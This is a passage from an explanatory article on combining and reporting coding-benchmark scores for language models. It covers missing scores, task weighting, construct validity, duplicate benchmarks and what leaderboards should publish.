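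The usual remedy is to standardise the scores, as principal component analysis does, so that every task has the same spread. But then a task on which the models barely differ may count as much as one that separates them clearly, even if the small differences are mostly noise. The result also depends on which models are in the table, as it does with ranks.

Standardising the scores of the three invented models leaves A first, but adding a fourth model that scores 5 on localization, 57 on editing and 25 on testing moves C into first place. The fourth model's very low localization score, perhaps the result of rarely returning a usable file path, widens the spread on that task and so shrinks A's advantage there. Dividing by a range fixed before anyone runs a model avoids this.

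### Missing scores

Tables of results often have gaps. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) notes that running a model on a whole task can be too expensive or need too much computing power. Developers may also leave out tests on which their model did badly.

The simplest way to handle a missing score is to average the scores that exist. The OpenHands Index does this, and it lists the number of completed categories beside each average. In its June 2026 table, the top 15 models had completed all five categories, so missing scores didn't affect their order, but they could affect the order lower in the table or in another suite. If model C had skipped the testing task, its average would rise from 49 to 61 and it would beat A. Any model can raise its average by skipping its worst task. When a task has low scores across all models, skipping it can help even a model that outscores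 the others on it.

The alternatives have problems of their own:

- **Use only the tasks that every model completed.** This is fair, but it ignores the rest. Without testing, A leads C by 75 to 61, and its great weakness disappears.
- **Count a gap as zero.** This is right if the model tried and failed, or if its users can't run it on that task at all. It is too harsh if nobody got round to running the test.
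- **Estimate the missing score.** On localization and editing, A averages 18 points more than B and C do. Adding those 18 points to the others' average on testing predicts a score of 51 for A, when the true score is 10. Estimates work worst for the uneven models that people most need to know about.
- **Report a range.** If C's testing score is unknown, its mean must lie between 40.7 and 74. The range is wide, but it is honest, and sometimes it settles the matter. A's mean is at least 50 whatever it scores on testing, so it would come first of the three anyway.

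A fitted scale also, in effect, estimates a model's missing scores, on the assumption that its other scores indicate how it would have done. Epoch AI limits the risk by requiring at least four benchmarks per model and by running tests itself, so that the index doesn't rest only on scores that developers chose to publish.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

For a buyer choosing one model for all work, a weighted mean is the right rule if the tasks are separate jobs and a failure on any of them does about the same harm. With each task weighted by how often it occurs, the mean equals the share of jobs the model will complete. If every piece of work needs localization, editing and testing in turn, the geometric mean is better, and B scores highest on it. Where the scores come from metrics that can't share a scale, such as accuracy and speed, majority voting is the safest choice, with a check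 for circular rankings. Trying two or three rules is worthwhile, because the choice between them hardly matters if the same model comes first under all of them. If different models come first, no formula can determine which weaknesses are tolerable, so the buyer has to decide.

**Sending each task to a different model** needs no combined score. Using A for localization, C for editing and B for testing would average 64, compared with 53.3 for the best single model. Using A for both localization and editing, and B for testing, would still average 63.3, so most of the gain comes from replacing A on testing. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because the best score in a noisy table is often partly luck.

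Ranks and win rates are unsuitable for tracking progress because they show only relative position. If every model improved by 10 points, no rank would change. An arithmetic mean over a fixed set of tasks works until the best models approach 100%. After that, a fitted scale can link old tests to new ones if enough models have taken both. The separate subtask scores should still be reported, since the average can rise while scores on one subtask fall.

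Averaging is the wrong way to find a weakness that affects safety or reliability, because good scores on other tasks can hide it. The minimum score reveals the weakness but is sensitive to noise. Suppose a model's true ability is the same on every task and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of three scores will typically be about 4 points below the true value, and the lowest of ten about 8 points below. Adding tasks therefore makes every model look less reliable by this measure.

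A required level for each task, set in advance, is usually better. It can be lower for a harder test, and it shows which task a model failed. One of the measures that Rofin and colleagues used adds the missing detail by measuring how far a model falls short. With a required level of 50 on every task, the average shortfall is

((50 − s₁) + … + (50 − sₙ)) / n, where any negative difference counts as 0

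This gives A 13.3, C 8.3 and B 3.3. Points above 50 don't count, so A's 90 on localization can't make up for its 10 on testing.

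## Choosing the tasks, weights and reporting of a suite

The choice of tasks can decide which model wins before anyone picks a formula for combining the scores. Shibaev and colleagues tested two Qwen models that nobody had trained further for issue fixing. These are their scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Method generation (Django) | 64.1 | 67.4 |
| Method completion (Django) | 60.2 | 43.5 |
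| Repair (Django) | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| **Average of the three Django tasks** | **57.2** | **52.6** |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.2 | 61.0 |
| **Average of all five** | **41.4** | **48.3** |

Qwen2.5-Coder leads Qwen3 by almost 5 points on the three-task suite but trails it by 7 on the five-task suite. Its lead depends on the completion task, without which Qwen3 would be ahead by 57.1 to 55.8 on the other two Django tasks. Adding either SWE-bench or LiveCodeBench alone to the three tasks would also put Qwen3 ahead.

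With 359 methods in the test, the completion gap is far too large to be chance. Shibaev and colleagues still call the reversal suggestive rather than definitive. The comparison involves only one pair of small models, and the SWE-bench scores come from other groups' reports, so the two models may not have been run in the same harness.

Neither average is wrong. A team that wants suggestions while typing could reasonably prefer Qwen2.5-Coder, and one that wants an agent to fix issues could prefer Qwen3. But calling either average "coding ability" would be a mistake without evidence that its tasks represent coding.

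### Evidence that a test measures what it claims

The ability that a test is supposed to measure is called a *construct*. Nobody can observe "software engineering ability" directly, so a claim to have measured it needs support. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, describe five kinds of evidence, to which the last column adds examples:

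| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The tasks plausibly represent the ability | Developers agree that fixing a Django issue is software engineering |
| Content | The tasks cover all parts of the ability | The suite includes review and test writing as well as editing |
| Convergent | Measures of the same ability agree | Two test-writing benchmarks rank models alike |
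| Discriminant | Measures of different abilities are distinguishable | One localization score predicts another better than a mathematics score does |
| Predictive | Scores predict a related outcome | Maintainers merge more patches from the higher-scoring models |

Discriminant validity is a problem for coding benchmarks, since a test of graduate-level science questions predicts LiveCodeBench scores about as well as another coding test would. Predictive evidence would be the most useful kind for a buyer, but it probably takes the most work to collect, because someone has to follow the models' patches into real projects.

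Berndt and colleagues examined the nine coding benchmarks in the launch reports of three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports. For each benchmark, the team recorded the ability its designers set out to measure and the main metrics. They left out FrontierSWE because its launch post gave too little information.

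| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of work | Ability | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | Long changes to open-source projects | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | 150 | Changes that a maintainer would merge | Coding | Pass rate, weighted rubric score |
| SWE Atlas | 284 | Codebase questions, tests, refactoring | Software engineering | Pass rate, rubric pass rate |
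| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Issues in nine programming languages | Software engineering (stated) | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | JavaScript issues with images or videos | Bug fixing | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | Issues in public and private projects | Software development | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 | Jobs at a command line | Command-line use | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Building web applications | Web development | Share of user workflows that succeed |

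Only two of the eight benchmarks come with an explicit statement of what they measure. Berndt and colleagues inferred what the other six measure from their tasks. Five benchmarks base their score on a single pass rate. The label "software engineering" covers long code changes in one benchmark, issue fixing in another, and questions, tests and refactoring in a third.

A single pass rate, such as the share of 300 issues that a model fixes, is a decent measure of how well the model fixes similar issues. It is much weaker evidence about software engineering in general, because passing tests on a patch doesn't show that a model can clarify requirements, design a system or review someone else's code. None of the eight task descriptions includes code review.

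The study is preliminary. One author extracted the labels with the help of a language model, and the team did not audit any validation the benchmarks' designers had done. The study shows that definitions are missing but does not show that the benchmarks are invalid.

A suite assembled from existing benchmarks will also have their gaps in coverage. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, found 273 benchmarks published since 2014, of which 34.4% test code generation, 17.7% code understanding, and 15.4% repair and maintenance. They consider vulnerability detection and code search neglected. A suite randomly sampled from these benchmarks would give about a third of its weight to code generation, regardless of how much new code its users write.

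### Where weights come from

Suites usually use equal weights, but these can be equal per benchmark or per task. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.1 of its index as the equal-weight average of three benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, these have 132 coding tasks (FrontierCode-AA), 66 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and 124 codebase questions (from SWE Atlas). One command-line task therefore moves the index twice as much as one coding task. If every task counted equally, Terminal-Bench's share would fall from 33% to 20%.

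The list of benchmarks matters as much as the weights. The index includes the questions from SWE Atlas but not the test-writing or refactoring tasks. Version 1.3, described in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, used DeepSWE where version 2.1 uses FrontierCode. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE had replaced SWE-Bench Pro. Replacing a benchmark can change a model's index score even if the model stays the same.

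Observed usage can also guide the choice of tasks. OpenHands based the five categories in its index on its users' traffic, which is better evidence of relevance than a designer's guess. But the index gives the categories equal weight, so a rare kind of request counts as much as a common one.

Traffic also comes from one product's users, who may have learned not to ask for things that agents do badly. If few people request large migrations because the attempts fail, usage weights will make that weakness look unimportant.

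Weights based on economic value would count what a job is worth as well as how often it occurs. Suppose that, of 100 jobs, 80 are small edits that take a developer 15 minutes each and 20 are migrations that take four hours each. The edits then take up only 20% of the total hours. Model P completes 90% of edits and 30% of migrations, while model Q completes 75% and 50%. P scores higher when the results are weighted by number of jobs (78% to 70%), but Q scores higher when they are weighted by hours (55% to 42%).

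The hours a task takes are only a rough guide to its value. A ten-minute review that misses a security flaw could cost more than a failed migration. A company can estimate such costs for its own work much more easily than the people who run a public leaderboard can for everyone.

A fourth approach is to favour the tests that add the most statistical information. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, did this for 12 benchmarks of robotics and spatial reasoning, with scores for 51 models. They added one benchmark at a time, always the one with the highest value of

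usefulness = spread × (1 − R²)

Spread is the Gini coefficient of the models' scores, which is 0 if all models score the same and rises as they differ more. R² is the share of the variance in a benchmark's scores that the benchmarks already chosen can predict. Four of the 12 benchmarks captured 78.5% of the total usefulness.

Selecting benchmarks this way could save a lot of money on testing. But the formula has no term for importance, so it can select a test of a skill that nobody needs. It can also favour noisy tests, because other tests can't predict noise. The Gini coefficient favours hard tests because it measures spread relative to the average score. The first benchmark selected has a smaller standard deviation than one of its rivals (18.1 points against 19.8) but a higher Gini coefficient, because its average score is lower. Statistical information is therefore useful for deciding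 which redundant tests to drop, but it is a poor basis for weighting the rest.

### Duplicate and saturated tasks

If a suite tests one skill twice, that skill gets twice the weight, even if nobody intended it. In two of Navasardyan and Davtyan's benchmarks, models have to point at places in an image, and the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.86. Another pair, about spatial relations, correlates at 0.88. When the researchers merged each pair into one column, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places in the ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight. Merging is also a choice, and the researchers don't present the new order as the correct one.

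The same thing can easily happen with coding benchmarks. Shibaev and colleagues point to the launch post for a Qwen3-Coder model, which gives results on eight coding-related benchmarks and sums them up as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Five of the eight test issue fixing in much the same way as SWE-bench, so a plain average would give issue fixing at least 62.5% of the weight.

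Dropping near-duplicates is the simplest remedy, but a second measurement of the same skill still reduces noise. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, keep both and make them share their weight. A language model converts each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1. A benchmark's weight is then proportional to

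1 / (sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, itself included)

For two identical benchmarks and one unrelated to them, the sums are 2, 2 and 1, so the weights are 25%, 25% and 50% instead of a third each.

Lin and Lin tested the method on 148 benchmarks by listing some of them several times. The copies moved models by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with shared weights. The method was no better than equal weighting at predicting model rankings on benchmarks left out of the calculation, so it protects against duplication without making the ranking more accurate in general.

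Missing scores can undo the protection. In the example, if a model has a score on only one of the twin benchmarks, the skill they measure gets 25% of the weight and the other skill gets 50%, instead of equal amounts. Lin and Lin therefore recommend calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has scores on.

A saturated task, one that every model passes, loses its influence on the ranking whatever its weight, because it adds the same amount to every model's average. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Software Engineering Tasks*, Gunawan and Amien (2026) gave 11 models five tasks: fixing a bug, adding a feature, refactoring a script, writing a launch announcement, and researching solid-state batteries. Each task earned 0, 1 or 2 points. All 11 models passed all three coding tasks, so the announcement and the battery report mostly determined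 the ranking. Three models did not get full marks for the announcement because they left out the keyword "K8s".

Kimi K2.5 came last in this ranking of software engineering ability, with 8 points out of 10. It got full marks on every coding job and lost both points on the battery report, where the harness garbled its web searches. Each model attempted each job only once, so one unlucky run could change a model's place.

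A saturated task can still be worth keeping as a minimum requirement, since a new model that fails it has a problem. But the suite's designers shouldn't claim that it determines 20% of the ranking.

### Looking inside a model to see what a benchmark exercises

Task names are an unreliable guide to the skills involved, so some researchers look for them in the models themselves. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, damage a model in specific ways and see which benchmarks suffer. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of a passage, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every ability, they then:

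1. estimated how much each of the model's parameters matters to the answers;
2. set the most important 1.024% of the parameters in certain layers to zero;
3. ran the damaged model on ordinary benchmarks.

The impact of an ability on a benchmark is

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing)

Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.3% to 73.5% when the model lost the parameters for recalling a passage. Guessing scores 0 on GSM8K, so the impact is about 0.05, or 5% of the original score.

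HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, had the largest impacts of the ten benchmarks tested. MBPP depended on nearly all the abilities. Kim and colleagues conclude that coding draws on a broad mixture of skills. That is plausible, but one wrong token can make a program fail every test, so almost any damage to a model might lower its coding scores. The team tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The abilities in the profile come from human psychology, so it can't separate fault localization from editing.

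Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature gets a short label for the concept it seems to represent. The coverage of a concept is

coverage = its activity on the benchmark's tasks / average activity of all concepts on those tasks

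A value of 1 means average coverage. On SWE-bench, the concepts with the highest coverage included web development, data plots and code testing, and those with the lowest included compilation and computer security. Anyone could have predicted this from the list of the benchmark's 12 projects, since none of them is a compiler or a security tool.

The method did better on MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, where it flagged the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis as possibly missing topics. A keyword search and a manual check confirmed that the test had no questions on either, which would have been hard to notice by browsing.

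For a software suite, the main limitation is that the concepts are mostly topics, and a topic such as Django validators stays the same whether the model has to find the fault, fix it or test the fix. Some labels are also too vague to use, such as "prepositions", one of the concepts on which a small Qwen model did worst in SWE-bench. The method can help a designer notice a missing subject area, but a missing subtask is easier to find by comparing the suite with a list of what developers do.

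*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a related use of such features, to estimate how redundant a benchmark is. If a few tasks activate most of the features that the whole benchmark activates, the rest probably add little. This method avoids running many models on every task.

### What a suite should publish

The separate scores belong beside the combined one, as Artificial Analysis does with its index. Averages also need an interval. For the index's three benchmarks, the standard error of the average is

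√(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃²) / 3

A score between 0 and 100 has a standard error of at most 50/√n, where n is the number of independent tasks. With 132, 66 and 124 tasks, the standard error of the index is at most about 2.9 points, and up to half of it comes from the 66 command-line tasks. A 2-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Repeated runs capture only part of the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the benchmark's leaderboard gives the mean, best and worst of five trials, along with scores by domain, cost and time. The best and worst trials show how much a model varies on the same tasks, but not how it would do on tasks outside the 34 in FrontierSWE.

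Publishing the result of every task lets other people make paired comparisons, try their own weights and look for broken tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* gives a 1 or 0 for each run on 6,271 tasks, though so far for only one agent. Each task also needs a description, because without the programming language, for example, nobody can easily check whether a model leads only in Python. Berndt and colleagues checked seven benchmarks and found that six name each task's project, four explicitly give the language, and two give a difficulty.

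The harness, its version and the model's settings belong in the table too. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* keeps the harness and reasoning effort in its downloadable data, while its chart shows each model at its best-performing effort. That is a fair way to compare what models can do at their best, but a buyer also needs to know the price. In Gunawan and Amien's study, four models got full marks, and their average time per task ranged from 44 to 355 seconds. (The paper's own figure, a 22-fold range, includes models that didn't get full marks.)

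Suites change, so scores also need a version. OpenHands (2026) publishes dated leaderboard snapshots with fixed identifiers, which lets others find the exact table that someone cited.

Finally, a suite should show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. For the two Qwen models, if the Django tasks are grouped to count as a third of the total, Qwen3 still leads by 45.5 to 30.8. If completion gets half the weight and the other four benchmarks share the rest, Qwen2.5-Coder leads by 48.4 to 46.5. Qwen2.5-Coder takes the lead when completion's weight passes about 44%. Reporting this threshold helps readers judge the result for themselves, since most can say whether completion is nearly half of their work.

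The same calculation applies to newer models. On the SWE Atlas leaderboard in autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5.1 on codebase questions and trailed it on test writing. Opus 5 has the higher weighted average only if codebase questions carry more than 60% of the weight. GPT-6 Astra trailed both models on both tasks, so no choice of weights could put it first.

### Proposals from the Django study

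Having found that training for issue fixing rarely helped with other Django tasks, Shibaev and colleagues recommend different evaluations for different purposes:

| Purpose | Recommended evaluation |
|---|---|
| Quick checks during development | One benchmark with one score |
| Research on training methods and smaller models | A suite of varied tasks |
| A narrow use, such as a company's private code | People judging the model on that work |
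| Frontier models | Open-ended trials, alongside careful studies with people |

Organisers of an open-ended trial, such as a hackathon or a bug-fixing day, could assign AI assistants to teams at random and judge both the results and the experience of using the assistant. This would test models on vague and changing requirements, which are mostly absent from fixed benchmarks. It would be a poor way to find which subtask a model is bad at, because a team can fail for many reasons and its members differ in skill. Studies with human judges are also expensive, and Shibaev and colleagues warn that judges may prefer style to substance.

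For suites, they want researchers to agree first on what counts as coding ability, which projects and languages matter, which kinds of task to include, and how to report the results as a readable profile. Their draft list of tasks runs from design and planning to security and maintenance. It splits debugging into reproducing a bug, finding its cause and patching it. Two of the authors drew up the list in discussion, and they ask people not to use it as it stands.

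They also want funders and conferences to reward benchmark maintenance. Researchers get credit for releasing a new benchmark but little for later repairing its tasks or checking for leaked answers. This may be the most practical of the proposals. SWE-bench Verified became uninformative partly because of leaks and faulty tests, and in a suite of ten neglected benchmarks, each would develop the same problems.

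### The case for one headline number

Broad testing is expensive. FrontierSWE allows up to 20 hours per attempt, so five attempts at each of 34 tasks could take 3,400 hours of agent time per model. Academic groups often can't afford that, and each additional benchmark may need its own harness. Shibaev and colleagues ran their longest harness test on only one model because of their budget.

A single number is also easier to read and remember. If a suite doesn't provide one, readers will probably choose their own, perhaps badly. Shibaev and colleagues cite a blog post that declared that Chinese models were winning because Qwen3-Coder scored 67% on SWE-bench and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. An average over several kinds of work would have been a better number to report.

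The best statistical argument for reporting only an average is that benchmark scores overlap so much. *BenchScope* reports that the six benchmarks on a public leaderboard of 4,576 language models contained only about 1.7 independent signals, and that two of the six had a rank correlation of 0.96. For models that are far apart, a profile of separate scores would mostly repeat what the average already shows. Shibaev and colleagues accept that benchmarks capture such coarse differences.

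The overlap is smaller when scores are broken down more finely. When *BenchScope* split the six benchmarks into 43 subtasks, using 188 of the models, the number of independent signals rose to 4.5. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, overlapped least with the other benchmarks. Two models in FAUN-Eval scored zero on localization because they lacked a similar ability, and an average can easily hide such a weakness.

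Publishing a profile alongside the headline number takes almost no extra work, since the separate scores already exist. The name of the headline number should match its tasks. One pass rate is enough for a score called "issue fixing in popular Python projects", but a score called "coding ability" needs evidence that the tasks cover the rest of the work.
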